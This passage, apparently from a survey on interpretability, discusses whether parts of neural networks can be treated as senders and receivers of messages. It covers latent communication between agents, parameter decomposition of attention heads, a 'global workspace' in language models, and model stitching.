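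Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, built a system for cases where the senders do have something to add. Three agents each read different Wikipedia articles, and a fourth must combine what they found. Sending three full caches would leave the receiver too little room to write an answer. Instead, each sender processes the receiver's question after its articles, and the method measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to each earlier position. It scores position *t* as

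$$S_t = Q_t\, C_t^2 ,$$

where $Q_t$ is the average attention from all the question's tokens and $C_t$ is larger when the attention comes mainly from a few of them. The second factor keeps a passage that answers only one part of the question from losing to passages that are vaguely related to all of it. The sender passes on vectors for the highest-scoring positions only.

In a small trial with 13 questions, an eighth of the positions, chosen in this way, contained 93% of the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. The best method that didn't use the receiver's question kept 68%. In the main experiment, with 50 questions, Qwen3-8B answered 55.3% correctly with a quarter of the positions, compared with 40.7% when the senders wrote reports. The receiver had no access to the articles, so much of the content probably came from the messages, though it may have learned some facts from Wikipedia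 during training.

The same questions about content arise when agents exchange ordinary text. In *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded a receiver's activations at tokens that followed a text message. They then removed or scrambled the message and used activation patching to restore the recorded activations. On questions from the 2Wiki test, this reproduced more than 96% of the changes the message had made to the receiver's answers. Activations recorded with a different message reproduced 41% of the changes in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B. The receiver was choosing from a fixed set of answers, so when the decision was close, activations from a different message could sometimes lead it to the same answer as the original message.

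## Are a model's parts separate enough to count as senders and receivers?

Senders and receivers are harder to identify inside a single network than when two language models exchange a cache. Engineers divided transformers into layers and heads, but training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one overall error, and it doesn't require any head to do a complete job by itself. If five heads share one computation, and each also contributes to several others, what one head sends to another may have no meaning on its own.

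### Modules with assigned jobs

Some networks have parts with explicit jobs. A neural module network turns a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" into a short program that finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. A separate trained module carries out each step. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the modules do what their names suggest.

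In the visual version of the task, the network gets two images and a sentence, and must decide whether the sentence is true. An object detector first draws boxes around possible objects. The "find" module gives each box a probability of containing a given object, such as a dog, and passes these probabilities to the next module. People can check this message directly against the correct boxes, which experts marked for 536 examples. The researchers scored the modules by F1, which is 1 when a module selects exactly the right boxes and 0 when it selects none of them. The detector's boxes were imperfect, so the highest possible average was 0.89.

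The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, but a basic network trained on the final answers scored only 0.11. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly, almost as many as a similar model without modules (71.7%). In one case, the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but the counting module returned the right number.

The counting module could do this because it also received the visual features of each box, which let it do some of the finding itself. Information also leaked through the words. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" already contains information about "red" from the context, so "find" can look for red cars and leave "filter" with nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues tried closing both routes, and also trained "find" and "filter" on separate examples with known boxes:

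| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1 of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Counter with access to visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with word vectors that exclude context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Even the best version was far from 0.89. More faithful modules also didn't reliably make the network better. In the visual task, the least faithful version tended to generalise best. In a similar task with text, however, training some modules on their intended outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 on a test that required kinds of comparison missing from the training questions.

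These results are a reason to check any label that designers give an interface. A message may not carry its intended content if the receiver can get the same information elsewhere, as Lowe and colleagues' agents could from the payoffs. Transformers have such alternative routes throughout, because all layers share the residual stream.

Mixtures of experts, which many large language models use, raise the same doubt. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Experts are separate in that one can run while another is idle. But designers don't normally assign them subjects, and the router and experts learn together from the model's prediction error. So the boundary between two experts isn't evidence that each has a distinct job.

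### Dividing the weights instead

In an ordinary network, one can look for groupings that training itself produced. The loosely bounded communities of heads in GPT-2 are one example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* goes further and gives up heads as the basic units. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, these directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

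Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. The method looks for a set from which the model needs only a few pieces at a time. It trains a second network to estimate how important each piece is at each token. If a piece is unimportant at a token, removing it, wholly or partly, along with any combination of other unimportant pieces should leave the output almost unchanged. If one piece raises a word's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

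The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 mattered at a typical token. In the second attention layer, which has six heads, none of the pieces in the query and key matrices belonged to just one head.

One of these heads would normally count as the layer's previous-token head, since about 60% of its attention goes to the preceding token. But attention to recent tokens comes largely from one query piece and one key piece that several heads share. When the researchers removed that query piece, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens attended to them much less. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect on this attention.

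The attention score explains how heads can share a piece. For head *h*, the score from position *i* to position *j* is, before scaling,

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j),$$

where *c* runs over the query pieces, $c'$ runs over the key pieces, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the positions. Only the middle factor depends on the head. All six heads read the stream along the same directions, but they differ in how much weight they give to a pair of pieces and at what distances. The query piece for recent tokens also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks. This makes some heads attend to nearby punctuation, and another to punctuation much further back.

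A group of heads therefore receives each message sent along one of these directions, and each head receives several such messages. A researcher who patches a single head replaces part of several messages at once. Heads may still divide the work in another way, as there is weak evidence that the heads that attend to recent tokens copy different information from those tokens.

The study also found that a short list of senders can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the fewest pieces that preserve this prediction found six. Some carry information about a female person from "princess" to "lost", and others respond to the verb. With only these six pieces, the probability rises to 0.895. But it falls below 0.0005 if an adversary can choose which of the other pieces to switch back on. A search that allowed for such an adversary kept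 150 pieces, including many that presumably suppress competing words. Methods that find a circuit by switching off everything else can therefore miss most of the parts involved in a computation.

The new units also have weaknesses. Removing supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some of these pieces matter a great deal in certain combinations. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is, and a different measure might produce different units. Nobody has yet applied the method to a large model.

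We can still treat what one layer passes to the next as a message, because the order of computation separates the two layers, however we group the weights within each. Neither layer needs to have a single function to count as a sender or receiver. The objection mainly affects claims about individual heads, and it may help explain why Mazaheri's patching results were less stable for single heads than for the whole stream.

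### Private messages and broadcasts

If the receiver can be a group of parts, we can ask how large the group usually is. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send a narrow message that a few later heads use to choose a name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that messages in the J-space reach much of the network. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding a small number of the Jacobian lens's word directions.

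Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly feed-forward layers respond to these directions. They put a vector of length one into the next feed-forward layer and compared the length of the output with the typical length for a random direction. In the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the response to the lens's directions was up to about ten times as strong as the response to random directions. At every depth, the response to the directions that individual neurons write to was about the same as for random directions.

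This test uses each direction alone, while a real activation contains much else that could change the response. A strong response could also come from only a few neurons, but a separate analysis of the weights found that directions in the J-space connect to neurons more broadly and more strongly than other directions do.

Attention heads can carry the same content to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copied the lens's directions without confusing them with one another. For comparison, they selected heads in the same way for other sets of directions, including a randomly rotated copy of the lens's own, and those heads copied much less well.

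The researchers then switched off the heads that copied the lens's directions. At the layers most affected, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The effect was much larger when the model had to use a concept from an earlier position. The researchers added a word's direction to the activations on a user's message and then had the model report what they had added. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9% when they switched off the copying heads, but did not fall when they switched off random heads.

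The broadcast has a limited range. The lens finds persistent, abstract content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. This could simply mean that the lens fails in earlier layers, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A ,$$

and increased α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country's normal activation to the other's. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one of them and then switched abruptly. Something in the model's processing does therefore change at about the depth where the lens starts to work.

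The J-space also has a limited capacity. About 25 word directions are typically active at once, but they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 at one or more of the middle layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the list contained 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only a few of them. The directions for many animals evidently represent the category together.

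Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of how the brain shares information. On this theory, specialised processors work largely on their own, and a workspace of limited capacity makes selected results available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, reviewed the comparison. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accept many of the parallels but have several reservations:

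- In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly or not at all. The experiment with mixed countries points to something similar, but they consider the question open.
- The capacity of 25 is well above the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, although the experiments with lists reduce this difference.
- The theory predicts neurons that specialise in the workspace, while the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else.
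- Loops between brain regions keep information active, whereas a transformer's layers run once in order for each token. Successive layers and tokens may partly make up for this.

The facts most relevant to the objection about boundaries are the lack of dedicated units and the lack of evidence, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules. They found a shared format that many parts use, but not the distinct processors that the theory says it connects. Here, "receiver" describes a role that any part takes on when it reads a direction, and the same part can have other roles at the same time.

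A message with many receivers is also easier to interpret than one with a single receiver. If dozens of parts read the direction for France, it has to work for all of them, so its effect in one task helps predict its effect in another. Two parts that communicate only with each other can use any code that works for both. The Jacobian lens averages over many texts, so it will probably miss such codes.

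### Joining two networks

If parts of one network share a format, separately trained networks might share one too. Model stitching tests this by joining the front of one network to the back of another. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who proposed it in 2015. If $f_{\le i}$ is the first network up to layer *i* and $g_{>j}$ is the second network after layer *j*, the stitched network computes

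$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

The map *T* is usually a matrix and a constant vector. Researchers train *T* and leave both networks unchanged. *T* can do little more than rotate, stretch and shift the activations, so success seems to mean that the two networks represent the same things in slightly different coordinates.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, as well as networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data. Stitching still worked when they replaced the sender with clustered random noise and used receivers trained to recognise handwritten digits or photographs.

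A simple case shows how noise can be enough. Suppose there are ten clusters of random vectors, one for each digit, with centres $n_0, \dots, n_9$. Let $t_0, \dots, t_9$ be activations that make the receiver answer 0 to 9. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, as is almost certain for random vectors with hundreds of entries, there is always a matrix *T* such that

$$T n_k = t_k \quad \text{for every } k .$$

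A vector near $n_7$ then makes the receiver output 7. The noise encodes which cluster it came from but not the shape of a handwritten seven. Stitching can therefore succeed whenever the sender's activations separate the right categories, whatever else they contain. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* shows that a close match between two representations limits the error after stitching, but the error can also be small without a close match.

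*Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out another problem, which is that *T* can use directions that have no effect on the first network's own behaviour. If we stitched the sender from the earlier two-bit example to a receiver that needs B, the combination would work perfectly, even though the original receiver ignored B.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test. If every circle in the training images is red and every square is blue, one network can learn to classify them by shape and another by colour. Stitching the first to the second works, because *T* can turn "circle" into "red". But the first network can't distinguish a red circle from a blue one, while the second, running alone, would call the blue circle a square. This difference appears only with images that the first network represents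 identically and the second represents differently.

Athanasiadis and colleagues make such images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the front network's activation nearly matches its activation for a real image. They train *T* on these altered images to reproduce what the second network does with them when it runs alone, then test the stitched network on real images. If the two networks ignore different changes to an image, the training targets will be wrong for the real images and the stitched network will match the second network poorly. They also compare the full set of predicted probabilities for each image, because two networks can give the same answer with very different confidence.

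Under this test, image classifiers that relied on different information no longer appeared so similar. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image also had less in common with ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. But the altered images are very different from those the networks normally process, so some of the disagreement may have little to do with how they handle ordinary photographs.

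Stitching is a problem for the view that a message's meaning is its effect on the receiver. On that view, a vector from the noise means "seven" once *T* connects it to the digit classifier, and "circle" means "red" in the other example. Both descriptions correctly predict what the receiver will do but don't show what the sender encodes. *T* was also trained to produce the right effect, so the effect depends on *T* as well as on the message.

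One could defend the view by counting more of the receiver's responses. For example, a digit classifier is usually less certain about a badly written seven than a neat one, and noise that encodes only the digit can't reproduce that difference. This defence requires tests on inputs that distinguish the possible meanings, such as blue circles. The trained projectors that connect a vision encoder to a language model, or a planner to an executor, need the same kind of test, since accuracy on familiar examples doesn't show that the two sides represent the same thing.
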